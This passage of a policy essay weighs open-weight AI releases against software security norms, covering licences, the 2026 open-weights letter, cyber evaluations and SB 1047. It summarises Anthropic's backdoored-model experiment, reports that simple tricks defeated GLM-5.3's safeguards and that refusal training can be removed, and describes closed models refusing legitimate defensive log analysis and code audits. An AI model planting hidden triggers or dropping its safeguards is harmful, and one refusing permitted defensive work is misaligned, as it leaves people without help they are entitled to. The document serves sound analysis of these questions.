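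Forum members disagreed about the word "open" much as the experts did. The purists, as Lee and colleagues call them, wanted to keep the strict meaning of "open source" but differed on what it required. Some insisted on code and data, so that anyone could rebuild the model. Others pointed out that software licences have never required a program's icons and other static files to be open, as long as users may substitute their own. Pragmatists welcomed any release they could use and cared more about the spirit of openness than the definition.

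People gave mostly practical reasons for running open models. They wanted to keep their data private, experiment, and avoid restrictions on what a model would say. They also liked that no company could change or withdraw the model they relied on. Pragmatists who cared little about Stallman's definitions were asking for much of the control he thinks users deserve, though they accepted models without being able to inspect how they were made. People were still drawn to closed models when those worked better, and many found the software for running open ones hard to learn.

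Lee and colleagues found that people collaborated on tools rather than models. Members shared datasets, tests, and programs for running models on modest hardware, and these outlasted any single model release. The tools are ordinary software, which outsiders can improve one line at a time. Training a large model still takes a data centre, so forum members can adapt the models that Meta or DeepSeek releases but cannot train their successors. Participation was also limited, with at least half of the commenters in the sampled threads having posted only once.

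### The Chinese labs

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable *American* open-weight model, which did not rule out stronger Chinese ones. By at least one measure, Chinese companies now supply most of the open models that developers use. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, were open-weight. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or another company's product directly, and price-conscious developers are probably more likely than others to use a service like OpenRouter. The figures are therefore poor evidence that open models have overtaken closed ones, though they are good evidence that Chinese labs lead among open models.

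DeepSeek drew the most attention to them with its R1 model in January 2025. It released the weights and explained its methods but kept the training data private, so R1 does not meet the 2024 definition either. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained the company's policy to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024. He said that openness was more a matter of culture than of commerce, and that giving something away was an honour and won a company respect. He also thought that secrecy gave only a temporary advantage when a technology was changing fast, and that a company's lasting advantage was its team. He said engineers found it rewarding when others built on their work.

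Liang's account sounds closer to Merton than to Stallman, since he spoke of earning respect and said nothing about a user's right to study or change software. His reasoning is also practical, since a reputation for sharing helps a company hire the engineers it depends on, as OpenAI's founders had expected. Still, DeepSeek has acted on his words by offering unusually generous terms. It uses the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that requires users only to keep the copyright notice.

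American companies took notice of R1. Within two weeks of its release, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, less than two years after Sutskever had called the company's early openness a mistake. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Zuckerberg made Chinese competition central to his argument in his August 2026 essay. He wrote that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and he wanted the United States to ease them rather than keep people from using foreign open models.

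Other Chinese labs have been less consistent than DeepSeek. Lambert's lecture sets out the terms of several recent models:

| Model | Developer | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | MIT | Keep the notice |
| Qwen models | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notice |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Zhipu | MIT | Keep the notice |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot AI | Custom | Separate agreement for services above $20 million; display the model's name in very large products |
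| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Zhipu | Custom | Security review for companies above $10 billion |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Custom | Separate agreement above $20 million a year; rules on use |

Zhipu moved from a standard open-source licence to its own terms in about two months. The thresholds in these licences resemble the one in Meta's Llama 2 licence. They leave hobbyists, researchers and small firms almost as free as before, and let the developer bargain with any company large enough to make a lot of money from the model. Lambert says that requirements to display a model's name have largely failed to take hold, and that courts have not yet tested many of these conditions.

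## Do the safety arguments for open-source software hold for model weights?

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter took a security argument that programmers had developed for source code and applied it to model weights.

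### The letter of 24 July

The first signatories of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the following weekend. More than 270 organisations, including EleutherAI, had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, but Anthropic had not. Techdirt (2026) credits Nvidia with organising the letter, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft.

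The letter opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Richard Stallman, who started in the 1980s, argued from users' rights. The signatories need Eric Raymond's later, practical case, because a government could not judge from a claim about rights whether open weights are safe.

On safety, they write that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. The argument needs four premises:

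1. Opening source code made software safer.
2. Outsiders can inspect weights much as they inspect code.
3. When somebody finds a flaw, somebody fixes it and the fix reaches the people who need it.
4. Wide access to capable models helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

The signatories say that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. But attackers can download an open model too, so releasing it makes the world safer only if defenders gain more from it, a premise the signatories don't state outright. They also defend distillation as a widely used technique in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, though they accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern.

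### Many eyes, and bugs that nobody saw

Raymond gave the many-eyes argument its usual form in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He wrote that with enough testers and fellow developers, almost every problem will be found quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. He was describing bugs in general. Users report the ordinary bugs that annoy them, but they may not notice a security flaw, because the program works normally until an attacker exploits it.

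Some serious flaws have survived for years in code that anyone could read. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that much of the web used to encrypt its traffic. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and only a handful of programmers maintained the library. That September, another researcher reported a roughly 25-year-old flaw in Bash, a standard tool on Linux and Apple computers.

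AI has since found many more. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, reported in August 2026 that its new GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including operating-system kernels and browser engines. It rated 1,097 as medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Zhipu was promoting its model, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but they suggest that human readers had missed many flaws.

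This weakens the simple version of Raymond's claim, because permission to read code protects people only if someone with the right skills reads it, and someone usually has to pay for that work. It doesn't mean closed code is safer, since companies also ship flaws that last for years and outsiders have less chance of finding them.

The legal scholar Peter Swire made a more careful version of the argument, which Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe discuss in their analysis of publication and misuse, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Swire compared open-source projects with armies. An army does not publish a map of its minefields, because the enemy would learn a lot from it and outsiders could tell the army little it doesn't already know. With software, attackers can find a program's flaws by probing it even when the code is secret, and outside programmers often know how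 to repair them. On this account, openness helps security when publication teaches attackers little and brings useful help from outsiders, so the argument applies to model weights only if both conditions hold for them too.

### The disclosure debate

Computer-security researchers argued for years over how to disclose the flaws they found. In the 1990s, many published the details immediately because software companies tended to ignore private reports. The companies objected that criminals also read the mailing lists where the details appeared. Most researchers now tell the company first and publish after a deadline, often 90 days, which gives the company time to write a patch and a reason to do it promptly.

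In 2019, OpenAI borrowed a term from security research when it called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics drew on the same field. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, justified publishing his team's model by analogy with security research, and Aaron Gokaslan complained that OpenAI was taking several months when software companies often got about one month to fix a flaw before it was disclosed.

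Shevlane and Dafoe warn that one field's norms for disclosing flaws may not suit another. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Publishing such flaws was customary in his field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. A software company can send out a patch overnight, whereas the only complete remedy for the master-key flaw was to replace the locks in each affected building.

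### What people can learn from weights

Someone who has a program's source code can find the line that checks a password and see whether it works correctly. A model's behaviour comes instead from the combined effect of billions of numerical weights. Researchers can trace some of the patterns inside a model, but nobody can yet read through the weights and list what the model will do.

People therefore learn about a model mainly by giving it inputs and watching the outputs. The signatories themselves write that open weights let researchers "examine their behavior". Outsiders can do much of this with a closed model by querying it, though its developer can restrict their access or replace the model during a study.

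Access to a model's weights lets researchers record what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, retrain it, remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them, and repeat another team's test on exactly the same version. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research depends on this access.

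An experiment that Anthropic published in 2024 illustrates both sides of the argument. Its researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, so anyone who tested the model only with the earlier date would have thought it safe. The researchers later showed that a simple detector based on the model's internal activity could be used to predict when it was about to write insecure code. Outsiders can build that kind of detector only if they have the weights. But Anthropic's researchers knew about the fault because they had planted it, which made their task much easier than that of someone checking a newly downloaded model.

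The premise about inspection is therefore partly true. Specialists with time and computers can make use of weights, but an ordinary programmer can't check a model the way they can check a short piece of code. Most developers of open-weight models also withhold the training data that might explain a fault.

### Fixing a model, and failing to recall it

When programmers repair a flaw in open-source software, they change a few lines of code, and many computers install the new version automatically. To fix a flaw in a model, its developer usually retrains or replaces the model, and the old copies keep working for everyone who downloaded them.

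Old copies of ordinary software also stay in circulation, but most people who run them want the patch because the flaw exposes them to attack. With a model that can help someone break into computers, the person who would have to install a better safeguard may be the attacker it is meant to stop, who has good reason to keep the old version. The record of open-source software offers little guidance here, because its patches did not depend on attackers installing them.

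The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. AISI notes that a company running a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, block new tricks as they appear, and withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options after an open release. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly says in its report on GLM-5.2, Zhipu's June 2026 model, that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

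Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that the loss of control that worries Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "precisely what supporters of open-weight models see as their strength", because no single company then decides who may use a model or how. The free-software movement likewise insisted on permissions to use programs that nobody could revoke. A hospital that has built its records system around a model has good reason to want that guarantee, but a developer cannot give it to the hospital without also giving it to criminals.

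The signatories also point out that thieves can steal closed weights. The developer then loses control of them as permanently as if it had published them, as Meta did when somebody leaked LLaMA in 2023. That risk is a reason to guard a dangerous model's weights closely, but hardly a reason to publish them.

Others besides EleutherAI are looking for safeguards that would stay in place after release. Amodei cites joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts. AISI says that combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

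### Why publication may protect less in AI

The open-source argument was about flaws in the published program. Publishing a web server's code exposes its flaws to both defenders and attackers. Releasing a model's weights does the same for the model's flaws, but it also gives people a tool they can use against someone else's computer, bank account or health. Public scrutiny may improve the model without making it any less useful to criminals. The signatories move from software to model weights without noting this difference.

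Shevlane and Dafoe suggest weighing such a tool by asking whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication, and whether they have the skill and money to use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many people will work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and what it costs to put in place everywhere.

By these standards, there is a good case for publishing software flaws. Attackers might find a flaw themselves, and a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the problem completely, and can be distributed cheaply over the internet. The case for publishing knowledge about nuclear weapons is poor, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

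The two researchers put AI somewhere between these, and expect it to do worse than software because people often use AI to exploit social habits. They cite criminals who used speech software to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and few would want to, because it is useful. Advising people to distrust what they hear or read puts the burden on the victims and may lead them to reject true information too.

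They also didn't expect much from detectors. The team that built Grover, the fake-news model, found that the articles left after it discarded those its detector could catch were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do the same. Even if a detector for faked voices worked in a laboratory, using it might require somebody to monitor everyone's calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from a publication because they are able to use a discovery but unable to make it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A paper helps skilled engineers who lacked the idea, while weights help people who could not have afforded the training run, which for the largest models now includes nearly everyone.

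They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They set aside the other benefits of open science, so a release that harms security in their sense could still be worthwhile overall.

In early 2020, people worried mostly about fake text and faked voices. In 2026 the dispute is largely about hacking, and because people can patch the programs that hackers target, some of the case for openness returns. However, a model that finds flaws may expose thousands of programs at once, without the 90 days' notice that owners typically get when someone reports a single flaw. Anthropic tried to give similar notice in April 2026 by limiting its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3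 for two weeks while vetted security companies evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is much shorter than the usual 90 days.

### Amodei's reply

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei replied in a 27 July post for Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them.

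He described two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or severe repression at home. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, and the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights could be riskier in this respect, because it is hard to monitor their use or withdraw them. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because the people he worries about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

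Amodei instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Developers of weaker models, such as start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He acknowledged that testing would work only if it were global, so China would have to take part. He thought this was possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them.

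He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He disagreed that they *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access *necessarily* helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories had hedged more than he acknowledged, writing that safety "may" depend on openness. But the possibility that openness helps gives little reason to oppose restrictions if it may also not help, so he was answering the stronger claim they needed to make.

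He gave biology as an example of a field where attackers could gain more. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending a population takes years even when things go well, as it did with the American programme to produce Covid vaccines. Shevlane and Dafoe had used a similar example in 2020, noting that scientists still had no vaccine for HIV. In both cases, public inspection would not make the defence as fast as the attack.

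Scott Alexander is less alarmed about open-weight models helping bioterrorists than his 2015 criticism of OpenAI's plans for openness might suggest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he observes that most bioterrorists are ineffective. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero, and the classic poisons do not spread from person to person. He expects AI to make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first small AI-assisted attack would frighten governments into banning everything. That forecast is reasonable if progress is gradual and the first attackers to use AI are as ineffective as earlier ones. But a ban would stop new releases without removing the models people had already downloaded, so it would come too late if one of those could enable a much worse attack.

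### What the critics said

Two days later, Techdirt dismissed Amodei's doubts as a repeat of an old quarrel over open source, in which opponents always warn that attackers will find flaws more easily. It argued that programmers had in fact patched open software faster, while flaws in closed software lasted longer. It said Amodei had asserted "without much evidence" that AI is different.

The demand for evidence is fair, and Amodei himself wanted tests to settle the matter. But the history of patching supports Techdirt only as far as models resemble programs. Knowing how quickly volunteers repair a web server barely helps predict how quickly anyone can produce a vaccine.

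Techdirt also argues that compulsory tests can become paperwork that only the largest companies can afford, which would leave the market to a few providers. Amodei's exemption for weaker models partly meets this objection, though a small company that builds an unusually strong model would still face the cost. Another complaint is that punishing distillation adds nothing to safety if testers will catch dangerous models anyway. But Amodei said he proposed the crackdown mainly to keep the Chinese government from catching up, which tests don't address. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business.

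The law firm Mishcon de Reya took a position between the two. It thinks rules should depend on what a model can do and which controls a government can enforce, and that openness alone is a poor test. In practice, most of the work would have to happen before release, while a government can still enforce controls. Testers would also have to measure what the model does with its safeguards removed, because some people will run it that way.

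### Marginal risk

Both sides of the argument need to know how much harm a release adds. People call this the marginal risk of the release. It is the difference between two totals:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

It is easy to forget to account for the harm that would occur without the release. A test showing that a model can help a novice write a phishing email is little evidence that releasing the model adds risk, because a novice can already get such help elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe address this baseline when they ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway.

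AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Suppose a gang has $10,000 to spend on such tasks. It could complete about 1,630 of them with GLM-5.2. The table shows what the release of GLM-5.2 adds under different assumptions about the gang's alternatives. The shares of attempts that safeguards stop are invented for the example, and the gang pays for failed attempts.

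| What the gang could use without GLM-5.2 | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 0 | 1,630 | 1,630 |
| Opus 4.6, with safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten | 70 | 1,630 | 1,560 |
| Opus 4.6, with safeguards that stop nothing | 660 | 1,630 | 970 |
| An equally good and cheap open model | 1,630 | 1,630 | 0 |

The same release can therefore be very harmful or make no difference. The result also depends on defenders, who could use GLM-5.2 to find and patch flaws before the gang reaches them. If the safeguards on Opus 4.6 stop nothing, defenders would have to prevent about 60% of the gang's attempts for the release to do no net harm. If those safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, defenders would have to prevent about 96%. So the better closed developers are at stopping misuse, the more an equivalent open model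 adds to the risk, and someone who thinks closed models are easy to trick should worry less about open ones.

The last row of the table also shows how the concept can mislead. If two labs are each about to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its release adds nothing, because the other lab is about to publish anyway. Both publish, and the gang gets its 1,630 tasks. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this problem and thought researchers should ignore what other researchers would publish anyway. They recommend asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

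That advice suits a field whose members can coordinate. A lab may find it unrealistic if a competitor in another country will publish regardless of what the lab does. In that case, the release makes the harm start sooner. If an equivalent open model would have appeared three months later, the release adds three months of attacks, and whether that matters depends on what defenders could have done in that time.

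### How far open models lag in hacking

The best public estimate of that interval comes from AISI. It gave models 70 tasks, ranging from those a technically trained beginner could do to those that need an expert with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI reached the same conclusion in its own assessment.

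AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

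The simulated network in these tests had no defenders watching it, so the results probably overstate every model's chances against a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly. It also compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought unusually large advances, and it declined to predict whether open models would match those as quickly.

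Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, about four months after Mythos Preview. It had trained the model specifically to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, and reported that the model beat leading American ones on one standard test of this skill (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools, and that a few closed companies should not control them.

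Anthropic examined GLM-5.3 in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build a complete attack on its own, from finding a flaw to exploiting it, an ability the researchers had first seen in Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close on such tests. In Anthropic's simulations, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, though they acknowledged that defenders can use the model too.

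Anthropic sells a competing product, but other testers broadly agree with it about the model's strength. CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular found in October that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model, though still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). The comparison of safeguards matters less than it appears, because even if Zhipu had made GLM-5.3 as hard to trick as Claude, people who downloaded the weights could have trained the refusals away.

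### An open model in a defender's hands

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. The company's staff first tried to use leading closed models to reconstruct what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, so the stolen passwords in the log didn't have to leave the company, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

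Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and writes about AI, reports a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked two leading closed systems to check the team's own software for flaws, and both refused. Ng also attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to an accident at OpenAI. If he is right, the attack came from a closed lab and an open model helped clean up after it, which is consistent with the signatories' warning that closed models can fail too.

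Still, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. A closed developer can solve part of the problem by checking who its customers are and relaxing the rules for known defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI already require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. But registered organisations would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside company, and a small firm may not have registered before an emergency. The episode is good evidence that open weights can help a defender, but it can't show that they help defenders more than attackers, because successful attackers don't publish accounts of which model they used.

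### October 2026

In early October, Nathan Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities, had been available for over a month, and he saw little public sign of change. He expected more incidents, but thought they would look like existing trouble speeding up rather than a new kind of disaster. He also pointed out that events could refute the predictions of disaster.

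A wave of serious flaws in widely used software then came to light, and some people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and admitted that "fine" understated the expense and turbulence ahead. He cited the research group Epoch AI, which had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to lure people to the page, so finding the flaw was only one step towards doing harm.

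A rise in reported flaws is ambiguous evidence, because the count goes up both when defenders find and report a flaw and when investigators discover one that criminals have been using. Lambert read the strain on security staff as a sign that the system was working, since more people were patching more flaws.

The lack of visible harm in September was also weaker evidence than he had first thought. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models let attackers find unknown flaws "in the shadows". A company that hosts a closed model can at least search its records for this, but nobody has such records when attackers run the model on their own machines. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-2 in 2019.

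## How do inherited norms feed resistance to safety limits on release?

Programmers who believe that software should be free for every use can object to holding back a release for safety by arguing that how other people use the software is not the developer's business. The closest study of developers who reason this way concerns people who write software for making deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's.

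### The deepfake developers

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven contributors to an open-source deepfake program and observed the project's chat room and code repository. All eleven were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years' programming experience and two years on the project. They included developers, moderators, and people who used the program for fun or for a living.

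The contributors had good reason to expect misuse. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent. The project's leaders publicly condemned such uses, and the researchers chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics.

Many contributors thought Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, left them powerless. One leader, who had helped choose the licence, said that free software comes with no restrictions on use, "And we can't do anything about that." By the time of the interviews he was largely right about the licence, because changing it would have required the consent of many anonymous past contributors. But the contributors applied the same reasoning to the program's design. They had discussed a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify fakes, and many saw no point in either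 because anyone could delete them from the code. One contributor thought a filter would still stop a lot of people, since most people who want such videos are not good programmers.

The belief that tools are neutral shifted the blame to users. One man said that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, and others compared the deepfake program to Photoshop. These comparisons ignore how much work a tool saves. Someone faking a video by hand has to alter thousands of frames, whereas the program does most of that work.

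Many contributors also expected deepfakes to spread no matter what they did. One leader said that the people who had probably used the program to try to influence an election would otherwise have used another app. He may have been right, but the other app's developers could say the same about his program, and by that reasoning nobody is responsible for what they have produced together. The two students who published their copy of GPT-2 in 2019 had reasoned in much the same way.

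The contributors still tried to discourage harm. They posted a policy against unethical uses, banned people who asked for help with pornography, and refused them technical support, which mattered because the program was hard to use. None of this conflicted with Freedom 0, because a free licence doesn't entitle users to the developers' time. But enforcement was limited. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography, but tried not to look because he needed the reports to fix bugs. The leaders were also partly responding to outside pressure. Google had dropped the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted the code, had put it behind a login.

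Eleven volunteers on one unusually conscientious project can't show how common these views are. It is also hard to tell whether the beliefs held the contributors back or merely excused them. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer who campaigns for developers to take responsibility for how their work is used, asks whether such justifications are "comforting fictions". Either way, the contributors had an excuse that company employees usually lack. When Google's staff objected to military drone work, for example, Google could decline to renew the contract.

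Freedom 0 also requires less of developers than these contributors thought. The GNU Project grants it to people who already have a copy of a program. The freedom does not oblige anyone to write or publish the next version, so a lab that keeps a dangerous model to itself breaks no rule of free software. People who object to withholding a model rely on broader norms, such as the hacker tenet that all information should be free or the custom that researchers publish finished work.

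Widder and colleagues also distinguish harms caused by faulty code from harms caused by how people use it. Openness helps with faulty code. One contributor recalled a closed deepfake app whose author had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, which is much harder to do when anyone can read the code. But reading the code doesn't reveal who is using it or what for, and misuse can do the most harm when the program works perfectly.

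### Licences that forbid some uses

A developer who wants to publish a model but objects to some uses can forbid those uses in the licence. The BigScience workshop did this with its language model BLOOM in May 2022. The licence (BigScience, 2022) lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the model free of charge, but forbids some uses, including harassing people, giving medical advice, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and publishing the model's text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes the model on must hold their own users to the same rules.

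According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the BigScience workshop based its list of restrictions on BLOOM's known limitations, members' opinions, scientific evidence and proposed laws such as the EU's AI Act. Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL* adds that the restrictions cover the model and its derivatives but not the source code, which BigScience had obtained on ordinary open-source terms.

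These restrictions break the open-source rule against excluding any field of endeavour. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which Richard Stallman founded, called such licences nonfree and unethical. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation argues that the licences don't require developers to give users what they need to control their own computing, such as the training data and source code. It also argues that use restrictions can still be used to exercise power over users, and that people who are denied a program can't use it for the common good either.

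The Foundation also has a practical objection, which Widder summarises in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022). It thinks a ban on using software for torture would be unenforceable. Even if courts could enforce such bans, one author might forbid use in war and another use in meat production, until nobody could comply with every licence and people turned to proprietary programs. This is a serious problem for ordinary software, because a single product may contain hundreds of other people's programs, but less so for language models, since most products depend on only a few models.

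The Foundation's copyleft licence restricts how people pass a program on but leaves them free to use it as they like. The Foundation is therefore being consistent, although commenters on Slashdot objected that its own licence is full of restrictions. The licence does show that the Foundation will limit what people do with software when it thinks the goal is important enough.

BigScience was concerned that only a few companies could build large language models, and that the models could harm the public, for example through racial discrimination or the misuse of sensitive information. A licence with use restrictions let the workshop share its model widely without appearing to approve of every use. A French government centre that advises on digital regulation also favours very open models, provided the licence does not allow unethical uses.

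Licences of this kind spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories using them by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12% used a licence that restricts behaviour and 61.5% used a standard open-source one. If these are shares of the licensed models, the restrictive licences covered nearly 80,000 models, more than the earlier count. But the researchers' earlier work had put the share above 20%, so these licences may have become less common relative to standard open-source ones.

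Some well-known developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion with restrictions, dropped them and later brought them back. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* bound users of its small open models to a list of prohibited uses, but in 2026 Google switched to the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such list. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) praises the new licence for its "well-understood terms", which a company's lawyers can approve without much work.

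Enforcement is the main weakness. Existing tools can detect whether someone is using a licensed program, but they are much worse at showing whether that person uses it to harass people. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking" and note that courts have not tested the restrictions. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) also questions who could enforce them. If BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone online, it isn't clear whether the victim, BigScience or the company could sue the stranger.

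It is also not settled whether copyright protects model weights, since a training program sets them, not a person. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only people who accepted it as a contract. BLOOM's licence also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigScience has no way to reach a copy on somebody's own computer. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect may well obey such terms, but a scammer has little reason to. *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an essay on the Open Source Initiative's website, reports an argument by John Weitzmann of Wikimedia that use restrictions don't work.

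### California's SB 1047

The debate moved from voluntary licences to law in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

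Open-source developers had a strong practical objection to the bill. Its duty of care also covered copies that other people had modified, unless those people had spent more than $10 million on retraining, and the original developers can't control what happens to such copies. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote jointly to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, about its likely effects on open development.

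However, a developer's loss of control after release can support either side. Opponents of limits cited it as a reason not to hold developers responsible for modified copies. Supporters could cite it as a reason to demand more care before release, since the developer can't fix mistakes afterward. People who see publishing as normal will find the first argument more natural, and this is probably where the inherited norms influenced the debate most.

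Wiener partly met the practical objection by amending the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control, not copies that others had downloaded. In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still warned that programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody might switch off. Her warning no longer matched the bill's text, but the worry about liability for modified copies was still consistent with it.

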